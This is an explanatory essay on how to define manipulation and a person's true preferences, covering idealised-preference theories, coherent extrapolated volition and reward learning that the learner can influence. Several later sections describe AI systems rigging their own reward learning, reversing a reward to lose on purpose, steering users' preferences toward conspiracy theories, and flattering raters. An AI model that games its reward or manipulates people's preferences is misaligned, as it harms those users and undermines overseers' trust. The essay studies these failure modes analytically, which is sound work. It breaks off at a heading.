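If we knew which preferences were really a person's own, we could say that manipulation makes her act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann turn this idea into a definition in an appendix to their paper on inferring preferences, which models a person as a reward function plus a planner. An agent overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour produces high regret, meaning that she does much worse by that function than she could have if the agent had acted differently.

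Suppose a woman's reward function gives a quiet evening at home 0.8 and an evening of online gambling 0.2. An app can show her adverts that make her gamble; otherwise she stays in and reads. The adverts lead to a regret of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so they override her reward function. An advert telling her about a concert she would enjoy even more than a quiet evening would not override it. The definition therefore separates informative adverts from manipulative ones, as Armstrong and Mindermann intended.

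But to use it, someone must already have decided what her reward function is. At least three explanations fit everything she does:

- She is rational throughout, and after seeing the adverts she wants to gamble.
- The adverts have taken control of her behaviour, but by coincidence they make her do what she now wants.
- She still wants a quiet evening, and the adverts make her act against that wish.

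Only the last explanation makes the adverts an override. If gambling is worth 1 to her once she has seen them, showing them leads to no regret. Armstrong and Mindermann think we should consider such a convenient change in her reward function very unlikely, and nearly everyone would agree in this case.

The man who values both privacy and safety is a harder case. A persuader who gets him to support email surveillance has caused high regret if privacy matters more to him, but perhaps none if safety does. He has never decided which matters more, so there may be no correct reward function for calculating his regret. The definition is therefore least useful for people with underdefined values, who are plausibly among the easiest to manipulate.

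It has another odd consequence, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Regret is measured against the best result the agent could have produced, not a neutral starting point. If an AI system could make a slightly irrational woman perfectly rational, leaving her alone would count as an override. Operating on her brain without her permission to make her rational would not, because she would then do as well as possible by her own reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their model doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or self-determination, which concern how others treat her rather than how well her life goes by her own standards.

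### Judging how a value changed

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to cause both. She thinks legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new value is good. She compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening to records and going to concerts. The other joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same value, so the difference in legitimacy must lie in how they acquired it.

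Ammann suggests that a change in someone's values is more legitimate the more they direct it themselves and the more easily they can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who becomes obsessed with jazz because a website keeps recommending videos about it falls somewhere in the middle. Nobody forced him to watch, but he didn't set out to change, and the company may have designed its recommendations mainly to keep him watching.

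She also argues that an AI system can do wrong by preventing legitimate change. If a government stopped people from trying unfamiliar ways of life, it would wrong them even if it satisfied all their current preferences. An assistant that only suggests hobbies to suit a man's present tastes does something similar on a small scale, because he may never hear the choir he would have grown to love. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how measurement can have the same effect. A student who came to university out of curiosity starts to concentrate on what her grades measure and pays less attention to everything else, so she may not notice that her curiosity is fading.

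People sometimes want their deepest values to change. Callard's music student, for example, wants to love classical music for its own sake, which she doesn't yet do. In many other cases, people only want to learn better ways of serving the values they already have.

Judging the process avoids much of the circularity in asking for a person's approval, because it seems possible to identify many cases of manipulation without first deciding which values are the person's own. For example, we can tell that an experimenter glued a false page to a clipboard, or that a cult locked its doors, whatever the people affected really valued. We can also set the rules for judging influence before anyone's values change, so that the new values don't affect the rules.

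Ammann's test still has gaps. Being able to stop is little use to someone if a gradual process removes her wish to stop before she acts on it. Some acceptable changes also can't be stopped halfway. A woman who has a child, for example, can't return to her old life if she dislikes what she is becoming. Her change is acceptable because she chose to begin, knowing roughly what she was choosing and that she couldn't reverse it. By that standard, Arneson's pill is legitimate if he takes it knowingly and illegitimate if someone slips it into his coffee, which seems right.

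A fair process is harder to define when all the influence comes from true statements. A teacher who discusses surveillance for an hour has to decide how to divide the time between terrorism and blackmail, and the facts alone don't determine the right proportion. So any definition of a fair process depends partly on values. But it requires much less agreement than a definition of what her students should want, since people who disagree about surveillance can still agree that neither side may lie to the students or hide what it is doing.

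Even a fair process might not lead him to a single answer. He might support surveillance if he hears about terrorism first and oppose it if he hears about blackmail first, though neither order is unfair. Knowing that nobody manipulated him wouldn't tell us which answer to act on.

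## Whether an idealised self would settle what a person values

We could try to choose between the man's two answers on surveillance by asking what he would want if he knew everything relevant. Philosophers call the preferences a person would have under better conditions, such as full information or longer thought, their idealised preferences. If a person could end up with only one set, they may have definite values even though their present answers depend on the wording, but if they could end up with several, idealising doesn't settle what they value.

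### The full-information account

On the full-information account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. Its best-known defenders put this in slightly different ways:

- Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asks which of a person's desires would survive if she repeatedly and vividly called the relevant facts to mind.
- Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), says that a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want or pursue if he knew himself and his circumstances fully and vividly and reasoned without mistakes.
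- David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), says that something is a value if we would want to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible.

Railton has good reason to ask what the idealised self would want for the actual self, because the two can need different things. If a woman is lost in a city, her fully informed self knows every street and has no use for a map, but would want her actual self to have one.

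Bernard Williams gives the usual example of why a person's actual desires are not enough. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams concludes that he has no reason to drink it, and defenders of the full-information account add that drinking it would not be good for him. Information can also create desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and so doesn't want any.

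The man who mistakes petrol for gin wants gin, and telling him the truth corrects his belief about how to get it without changing his aim. The man who can't decide about surveillance may be right about every fact and still have no settled view of how much privacy is worth how much safety. So the petrol example supports correcting people's mistakes about how to get what they want, but it gives little reason to expect that information will also settle what they want.

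### Why idealise at all?

Most defenders of the account are subjectivists, in the sense that they think things are good for a person because she wants them. David Enoch argues in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that this leaves them with no good reason to idealise her. We check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, it makes sense to inform a person before consulting her desires if they are only evidence of what is good for her. But if her desires make things good for her, there seems to be no reason not to use the ones she has. Enoch suspects that subjectivists idealise simply to avoid absurd results, such as petrol being good for a man who wants to drink it.

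Sobel replies that a desire based on a mistake is not really a desire for the thing as it is. The man wants the petrol only as he falsely imagines it. Sobel compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenter might have her rinse her mouth between samples and vary their order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. He only wants her to know what each flavour tastes like, and he can do all this without believing that there is one she ought to like.

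This seems a good answer to Enoch, who in any case exempts theories openly meant to revise our ordinary idea of value. But it justifies only telling people what their options are like. Philosophers often add other conditions, such as being calm, feeling sympathy for others or having no conflicting desires, and these need a separate defence. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this justification if it cannot give the person an accurate forecast of her options, and he and other philosophers have doubted that it can.

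### Whether anyone could be fully informed

David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988) that there are many ways to represent the same facts, and that they can move a person differently. A smoker could learn about cancer from a graph, a photograph of a diseased lung or an afternoon with a dying patient. Choosing the most vivid one would not help, because equally vivid representations can still have different effects and because vividness can mislead. A film of an appendix operation, for example, might put someone off surgery she badly needs.

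A defender can answer that the informed person only needs an accurate impression of what it would be like to live through each option. The patient will be asleep during the operation, so the film doesn't show her what she would experience. This answer works fairly well for choices about one's own comfort. It works less well for surveillance, which would affect millions of people so differently that no single experience could show what living through it would be like.

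Even for one person's life, an accurate impression of every option may be impossible. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. A woman who has already kissed many people can't find out what a particular kiss would have been like if she had never kissed anyone before. The commenter who told Armstrong that people would have firmer preferences after living in each of two alternatives faces the same difficulty. Whichever life someone tries first will affect what the other is like for her. (Some experiences, such as having a child, may also change what she cares about.)

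Perhaps she could live one life, forget it, live the other and then recover both sets of memories. But she would need some character to compare them, and a cautious woman may judge the same adventure differently from a bold one. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubts that the actual woman would accept a fully informed person as an authority on her life. Don Loeb, writing in the same year, thought the informed person would be so different from her that it is hard to see why that person's wishes should matter to her good.

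These objections are most damaging to the idea of a self who knows everything. A woman choosing between Rome and Oslo can probably learn enough from a week in each, unless the order of the visits affects which city she prefers.

### Many informed selves

A fully informed person may also be able to end up with any of several sets of preferences. Nora, for example, cares about the environment, her friends, her health and having interesting work, but has never decided how much of one she would give up for another. If she knew more and made her values consistent, she might become a scientist, an organic farmer or a campaigner who rarely sees her friends. All three would know the same facts, and each could trace her outlook back to something Nora cares about now.

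Nora might even become a saboteur who blows up coal-fired power stations. Someone who thinks sabotage is wrong whatever anyone wants can rule out that self as an ideal, but a subjectivist can't rule it out on that ground. Subjectivism may therefore leave Nora with more possible ideals than rival views do.

One way to choose between Nora's possible idealised selves is to pick the one most like her today. But we could measure likeness by how many of her values survive, by how strongly she holds them or by how much of her life they affect. It is also unclear why likeness to her present self should matter so much, since we idealised her because she might be mistaken.

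Another possibility is to let the ideal selves vote. Suppose there are nine, excluding the saboteur, and they rank the three lives as follows.

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Campaigner | Scientist | Farmer |
| 3 | Farmer | Scientist | Campaigner |
| 2 | Scientist | Farmer | Campaigner |

If the life with the most first choices wins, Nora should become a campaigner. If each self gives two points to her first choice and one to her second, the scientist wins with 11 points, and the other two get 8 each. If the life with the fewest first choices drops out and the selves vote again on the remaining two, the farmer beats the campaigner by five votes to four. Full information about the three lives does not determine which voting rule to use.

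Nora could instead look at all her ideal selves and decide which to trust. This would leave her in charge of her own life, and since every ideal self is well informed, none would advise her to drink petrol. But she would be choosing with the same limited understanding that made idealising attractive. And if her choice depended on which self she met first, she still wouldn't have a single answer.

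### Two arguments in opposite orders

Even someone who hears every argument can end up in different places. Imagine that Tom has £100,000 to divide between his family and a charity that helps strangers. At first he means to split it equally. He then hears two arguments:

- The charity argument says that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a relative's. It persuades him to give the charity £30,000 more, but only if he already means to give it at least £40,000. Otherwise the argument strikes him as cold.
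- The family argument says that people have special duties to those close to them. It persuades him to give the charity £30,000 less, but only if he means to give it £60,000 or less. Otherwise the argument strikes him as an excuse for selfishness.

| Order | Gift to charity at first | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity argument first | £50,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| Family argument first | £50,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

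In both cases Tom has heard everything, and hearing the rejected argument again would not change his mind. The numbers are invented, but people plausibly judge an argument partly by how well it fits what they already think. The experiments with trolley cases suggest that even professional philosophers can adopt different principles depending on the order in which they consider examples.

A fully informed Tom would know about this effect, but that wouldn't oblige him to correct for it, for instance by going back to an equal split. If he now means to give £80,000, he can agree that the other order would have led him to give £20,000 and feel lucky to have avoided it.

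### Choosing the procedure

To get one answer from Tom, we have to decide the order in which he hears the arguments, whether he should be calm or moved, and whether he thinks alone or with others. If nothing is valuable apart from what people want, we have no independent right answer to test these procedures against.

Asking Tom which procedure he prefers may not solve the problem. He may be as undecided about this as he is about the money, perhaps wanting to be guided by sympathy but also distrusting it. We would then have to choose another procedure to settle how he should reflect. If he does have a firm view, it may be mistaken. A man who wants to hear only his priest's side, for example, may be making a mistake as serious as drinking petrol. Following Tom's present view about how to reflect would leave no way to correct such a mistake.

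If we let an idealised Tom choose the procedure, the choice depends on which idealised Tom we ask. The one who would give £80,000 thinks it was right to hear the charity argument first, because it protected him from a bad excuse. The one who would give £20,000 is equally glad that he heard the family argument first. Each approves of the procedure that produced him, so we can learn as little from his approval as from a manipulated person's.

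Nora's nine selves have a similar problem if they try to vote on the voting rule. Each self prefers the rule that leads to the life she wants. Four therefore want the option with the most first choices to win, three want a second round and two want a points system. They rank the rules exactly as they ranked the lives, so each rule would win a vote held under that rule.

Adding more checks doesn't solve this. We could have ten copies of Tom think about each step for a year, but someone would have to decide how the copies argue and what happens when they disagree. A hundred copies and a thousand years might seem better still, and there is no obvious place to stop. In practice we can stop when further checking no longer changes the result, but in Tom's case it may always change the result.

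Some people conclude that we must partly create our values. Suppose Tom knows every relevant fact and asks how much to give. On the full-information account, he should give whatever he would want to give if he were fully informed. He already is, so the answer depends on what he wants to give now. If he is still undecided, he has nothing left to discover and has to make up his mind.

A person may have to judge his possible ideal selves before he is fully informed. For example, a gentle man might learn that years of study would make him cruel and that he would then be glad of the change. He can treat this as a warning about the studies rather than a discovery about what he really values. On this view, a person's ideal selves are advisers. He can learn a lot from them, especially where they agree, but he has to decide how much authority to give them.

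One worry is that such a decision would be arbitrary. If nothing makes £80,000 a better answer than £20,000, Tom might as well toss a coin. He need not feel indifferent, though. He may care deeply about both his family and the strangers, and by choosing he may commit himself to living in a certain way. That makes the choice important to him, but doesn't give him a reason to choose one amount over the other. It also matters who chooses, because an adviser who calculates the answer by picking one order of arguments has settled part of Tom's values for him.

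### Convergence and more modest ideals

Realists about value, who think that some things are good regardless of what anyone wants, can reject this conclusion. On their view, if two informed versions of Tom still disagree, at least one of them has probably missed something. They can also easily answer Enoch's question about the watch, since they think idealising makes Tom better at detecting what is valuable. But they have to explain how people can learn these facts by thinking about value, and they need a way to tell which version of Tom is mistaken.

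The philosopher Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), defends convergence differently. He says we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and he expects fully rational people to want the same things in the same circumstances. On his account, being rational includes knowing the facts and looking for desires that fit together and justify one another. He points out that argument has helped settle some bitter moral disagreements, such as the one over slavery. Other disagreements may persist because people have not reflected freely, as when they defer to a religious authority. Smith accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no reasons of this kind.

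The end of slavery is some evidence that moral argument leads people to agree, but war and political power also helped to end it, and moral philosophers show little sign of converging on the questions they still debate. It is also unclear why people with coherent values should all have the same ones. Sharon Street (2009) describes "ideally coherent eccentrics", such as a person who consistently doesn't care about pain they will feel on a future Tuesday. Most of us find this bizarre, but it is hard to identify a mistake of fact or logic that such a person must be making.

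Partial convergence is much more plausible than full convergence. Nora's ideal selves disagree about her career, but they all want clean rivers and reject some obviously harmful ways to live. An adviser who knew only this could help her avoid some mistakes.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, gives up full idealisation while keeping the idea that information matters. He distinguishes three views of what makes a person better off:

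| View | The preferences that count |
|---|---|
| Actual | Those she happens to have |
| Informed | Those she is able to form with accurate information and careful judgement |
| Ideal | Those she would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities |

Fumagalli defends the informed view and calls the ideal one extreme and untenable. On the informed view, a preference can rest on incomplete information and need not fit perfectly with all the person's other preferences. He also thinks the amount of information a person needs may reasonably depend on who she is and what she is choosing. A patient considering a knee operation needs to know how often it works and how long recovery takes, but not what every possible life would be like.

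This avoids the objections about superhuman selves, and a good doctor probably already thinks this way. But somebody has to decide how much information is enough, and critics say that this requires a judgement about what matters. The problem is small when further information would make no difference, but much larger for Tom, whose answer depends on which argument he hears first, even if he hears both.

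We could also stop looking for one kind of preference that overrides the rest. Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that respecting a person means giving weight to both her choices and her preferences, with extra weight for preferences that are informed and coherent. He is writing about respect, not welfare, and thinks even a mistaken choice expresses who a person is. On this view, Tom's wish for an equal split still has some weight, even if he would want something else after hearing the arguments.

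### Coherent extrapolated volition

Idealisation has also influenced thinking about what a very powerful AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that such an AI should begin by working out what humanity would want under better conditions. Its simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to ask for box A, from his volition, which is to have box B.

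For humanity as a whole, the AI would extrapolate what people would want if four things were true:

- They knew more.
- They thought faster, which Yudkowsky takes to include thinking better.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the extrapolation should reduce his hatred and see whether he still wants to.
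- They had "grown up farther together", so that their values developed through contact with other people and not in isolation.

The AI should also take account of how people would want it to carry out the extrapolation. Yudkowsky names three problems it could run into.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The extrapolation has several likely results | You have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
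| Muddle | A person's wishes contradict each other | You won't want a banana if you get one, but will complain if you don't |
| Distance | The result is hard to explain to the person as she is now | At short distance you would readily agree, and at long distance you would find the result incomprehensible |

Tom's case has a lot of spread if he is equally likely to hear either argument first. Distance matters because a claim to know what someone would want is easy to abuse. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life a helpful person should go no further than what a friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that.

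"Coherent" means that the AI should act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly disagree. Elsewhere it should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely or ask a programmer instead of guessing.

A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so this is not majority rule. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose the AI extrapolates far enough to predict that our future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky says this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it.

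We can apply the same idea to Tom, though Yudkowsky designed it for humanity. At both end points, Tom gives at least £20,000 to the charity and at least £20,000 to his family. An adviser who acted only where the two end points agree would pay out those sums and let Tom decide what to do with the other £60,000. This seems much better than picking one end point and calling it his true view. It works because the end points overlap, but it doesn't settle how to divide the remaining money, which is the hardest part of the decision.

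It is uncertain whether the AI would find much agreement. The forum post *CEV* argues that coherence becomes harder to find the further one extrapolates. People's ideas of who they wish they were may differ more than their everyday wishes do. Someone in the same discussion suggests finding the agreement first and extrapolating from that. But people can agree because they share a mistake, as when everyone at a party wants a drink from a bottle without knowing that it contains petrol.

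Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, expects agreement on some things and not on others. Even after learning more, nearly everyone might want an AI not to kill them, while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the killing and not intervene over toppings. If an extrapolation found no agreement even about the killing, the programmers should suspect that they had chosen a silly way to extrapolate. This advice is sensible, but it means judging the procedure by whether it gives an answer the programmers already expect. It is hard to see how they could do this for questions where they don't know what answer to expect.

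Arbital also considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could offer him all three at once and see which he picks, work out which he would enjoy most, or let him choose his own toppings. It could also predict what he would ask for after learning that his preferences run in a circle. If that prediction depends too much on how someone explains the circle to him, Arbital recommends going back to one of the simpler methods. Which one hardly matters for pizza, but the simpler methods could also disagree about who should receive medical treatment, where the choice between them might be important.

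The problem of choosing a procedure arises here too. Yudkowsky wants the AI to ask what procedure people would prefer and switch to that one. He accepts that the programmers must first supply a procedure good enough to start with. Different starting procedures might all lead to the same final one, but they might instead lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. In that case, the programmers' choices could have a huge effect on the future. Yudkowsky is fairly relaxed about this as long as every possible result is a good place to live, but judging that again requires some standard for a good result.

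Later in the same essay, he partly withdraws his rules about agreement for a related reason. If the first procedure forces people to compromise, they may never be able to replace it with one that doesn't, because they would have to compromise on the replacement too. He now thinks a strong enough agreement should perhaps be able to rewrite the procedure completely.

The way an AI combines people's wishes can also matter a great deal. A note added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a danger in one method of bargaining, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose that 1 percent of people truly want to make everyone else's life hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as paradise is good. If paradise is worth 1, the value of failed talks to everyone else is

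0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1 percent could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. A different starting point for the talks would take away that power without changing anyone's values.

Yudkowsky considers one possible safeguard, a tolerant and broad-minded "Last Judge" who would see the result before the AI acted on it and could only approve or reject it. But he points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to that. A judge from that time might have rejected a future that most of us think is far better than the past. Today's judge could make a similar mistake, but without a judge, nobody could notice if the extrapolation had gone wrong.

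## Learning preferences that the learner can change

The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal works out what people want before it acts, but most real systems learn and act at the same time. A music service, for example, learns what a woman likes from the songs she plays, but the songs it offers also affect her taste. If the company rewards the service for every song she finishes, the service can get more reward by becoming better at finding music she likes, or by leading her to like music that is easier to supply. The second result can happen without anyone intending it, because a program that learns by trial and error repeats whatever has brought it reward.

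### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who can ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who treats the answer as final. Banking is easier, so aiming to be a banker earns the child a reward of 10, while aiming to be a doctor earns 1. How much the child can gain by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each would say.

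| What the child knows | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, whatever the other says | Unriggable but influenceable | It can change the answer but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | It decides the answer |

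Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't affect. The learner's actions then only help it discover those facts. Learning is unriggable if the learner's actions can't change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. If they can change that average, the process is riggable.

In the middle row of the table, the total is half the banker's reward function plus half the doctor's, whichever parent the child asks. But the parents sometimes disagree, and then the answer can't simply reveal a fact about which career is right, because the same fact would have to make banking right if the child asked the mother and medicine right if the child asked the father.

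Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its programmers reward it when its side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded when its side loses. Whether or not it does, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the reward.

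A riggable process can lead to choices that are worse by every reward function under consideration. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point, whichever career is right. A child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking the father would have been one point better for either a future banker or a future doctor.

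Armstrong and colleagues also trained programs on a version of this problem in which a simulated robot moves around a small grid. When both parents would have said doctor, the robot avoided asking either. It kept giving each career half the weight and collected the money meant for bankers, which was worth 4.9 points under that weighting. By the doctor's reward function, it earned −0.1, but it could have earned 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope.

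### Choosing how to ask

A system that can predict how wording affects answers can do the same with a single question. For example, an assistant might ask a woman whether she wants option A or B. She says A with probability 0.8 under one wording and 0.3 under another. The assistant earns 10 points for delivering what she asked for, minus 2 points if it delivers A or 6 if it delivers B, so it nets 8 points for A and 4 for B.

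| Wording | Average result for the assistant |
|---|---|
| First | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 |
| Second | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2 |

The assistant gains 2 points by using the first wording, and would still use it if doing so carried a 1-point penalty. The process is riggable, even though the assistant always delivers exactly what she asked for and she may never have a reason to complain.

If she has a settled preference, the programmers can fix this by making the assistant treat her answer as evidence. Suppose half of all such people really prefer A. Under the first wording, everyone who prefers A says A, but so do 60 percent of those who prefer B, so 80 percent say A overall. If she says A, the assistant should raise its estimate of the probability that she prefers A from 0.5 to only 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and if she says B, it should lower the estimate to zero. The average of these estimates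 is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, the same as its starting estimate. This holds for any other wording too, so the assistant can't gain by steering its own estimate, and it does best by choosing the wording that gives it more information about her preference.

This solution assumes there is a fact about which option she prefers. If her preference is underdefined, the only fact may be that she tends to give one answer to one wording and a different answer to the other.

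Armstrong and colleagues show that programmers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying it to what would have happened under a fixed default. If they tell a program to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, the program can write the reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward someone would have written had nobody switched the program on, nothing it does can change that reward. They could likewise tell the assistant to deliver whatever the woman would have said under the second wording. This removes the assistant's reason to pick a wording, but only because the programmers have already picked one.

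According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Avoiding rigging completely therefore means that people can't correct the process later, so they have to choose it well at the start.

### When the preference itself changes

The assistant's choice between two wordings affects which preference it records. A system that someone uses every day may also change what that person prefers. Carroll and colleagues built their 2024 model to represent this kind of change.

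Researchers usually use a Markov decision process to model a system that makes a series of choices. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a person's state of mind, *θ*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the system's actions can change *θ* as well as the world. A person in one state of mind can also score events that would happen while she was in another, so she can give a low score to a future in which she is manipulated and happy about it.

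They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, is an example. The model gives these scores for each step:

| Bob's state of mind | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| As he is now | 10 | −100 |
| As a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

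If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if it leaves him alone, he returns to his present state of mind. Suppose the system tries to maximise the total of Bob's scores, where he gives each score according to his state of mind at that step.

| Number of steps | Total if it always leaves him alone | Total if it always shows him conspiracy theories |
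|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over *H* steps, the total is 10*H* if the system leaves Bob alone and 100*H* − 200 if it influences him, so influencing him gives the higher total when *H* is at least 3. The system gets one very bad score at first, but Bob gives much higher ones afterwards.

Even accurate scores would show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if 100 points meant the same to the present Bob and the later Bob. Comparing their scores also gives each of them a reason to exaggerate. The present Bob could protect himself by scoring the influence at −10,000, but the later Bob could then raise his own score to outweigh it, and so on.

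Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples makes the reply less convincing. A person's present self gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Her influenced self gives them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone. But over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences her against the wishes of both selves because her influenced self gives higher scores to everything.

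Bob's scores could also describe a change that most people would welcome, as in the version of his story where he grew up in a sect. Carroll and colleagues use the same scores for Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want a nudge, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

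### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that programmers could give such a system. The last column assumes that Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist, that Diana is tired, and that the system plans at least three steps ahead unless its objective limits it to fewer.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Result for Bob and Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's state of mind at each step | Influences both |
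| Final | Her state of mind at the end | Influences both |
| Initial | Her state of mind at the start | Leaves both alone |
| Natural-shift | The states of mind she would have had without the system | Leaves both alone |
| Constrained | Her state of mind at each step, but the system may not alter how it develops | Leaves both alone |
| Myopic | Her current state of mind, looking only one step ahead | Leaves both alone |
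| Privileged | One state of mind that someone has picked as the right one | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every state of mind she could reach, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Leaves both alone |

The real-time objective resembles that of a recommender system that tries to maximise clicks over a long period, since people click according to what they want at the time. The final objective permits even more influence, because the scores of earlier selves don't count. Converting Bob is worthwhile after a single step, because he will then look back and give that step 100 points instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity between this objective and the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

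The initial objective protects Bob only if he is not already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. If he is, the system will keep him one, and if he recovers anyway, it will turn him back. The initial objective can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit's would-be poet, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he is.

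The natural-shift objective accounts for the ways a person would have changed anyway. A system trained on it still pushes Derek into poetry, because without the system he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. A system trained on the constrained objective leaves Derek alone, but a tutor or therapy chatbot trained the same way couldn't change how anyone thinks, even though that may be why people use one. For both objectives, programmers have to estimate how a person would have developed without the system, which may be difficult if she uses it every day.

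A privileged objective works well if someone chooses the right state of mind to base it on. Coherent extrapolated volition is one proposal for making that choice. The choice is the main difficulty, and even a good choice may not last, as when serving Derek's ambition destroys that ambition.

The last objective permits influence only when no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst result, so the system may encourage either career. This seems a sensible way to help someone who is undecided, though it leaves open which career to encourage. The objective is also very cautious, because every version of the person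 that the system could bring about has a veto. The trainer may not nudge Diana, for instance, because her tired self has a veto too.

None of the eight both leaves Bob alone and nudges Diana, unless someone gives priority to a different kind of self in each case. One objection is that the model leaves out what matters, such as whether the system deceives Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice. They also suggest letting people score the change from one state of mind to another, which their model doesn't allow. Bob could then object to how he became a conspiracy theorist as well as to what he would watch afterwards. That would help in Bob's case, but the system would still need a rule for which of his selves' objections count.

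Most of these failures occur in small invented examples. The examples show that each objective on the list is unacceptable in at least one case, which is a much weaker result than showing that each would often fail.

### Planning less far ahead

In Bob's case, a system that plans only one or two steps ahead does not influence him. Limiting how far a system plans can therefore remove some incentives to influence people. It rules out plans that need more steps than the limit and leaves less time for later gains to make up for an early loss. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of problems in which a person can change her state of mind only once. They prove that if influence leads to a higher average score per step than the system could achieve without it, influence is always optimal for a system that plans far enough ahead.

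But some influence is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. A misleading headline gets a click, but the disappointed reader then trusts the site less. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose the headline, while one that looks further may avoid it because it loses readers. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon could reward a system for encouraging addiction, which takes time to develop. Flattery may also work within a single reply, so a chatbot could use it without planning ahead.

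It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender might pick one video at a time, choosing whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the company repeatedly retrains it on what viewers did next, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up choosing the same videos as a recommender that planned the whole session. Real recommenders are more complicated, and nobody had studied how far this applies to them.

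### Experiments with simulated users

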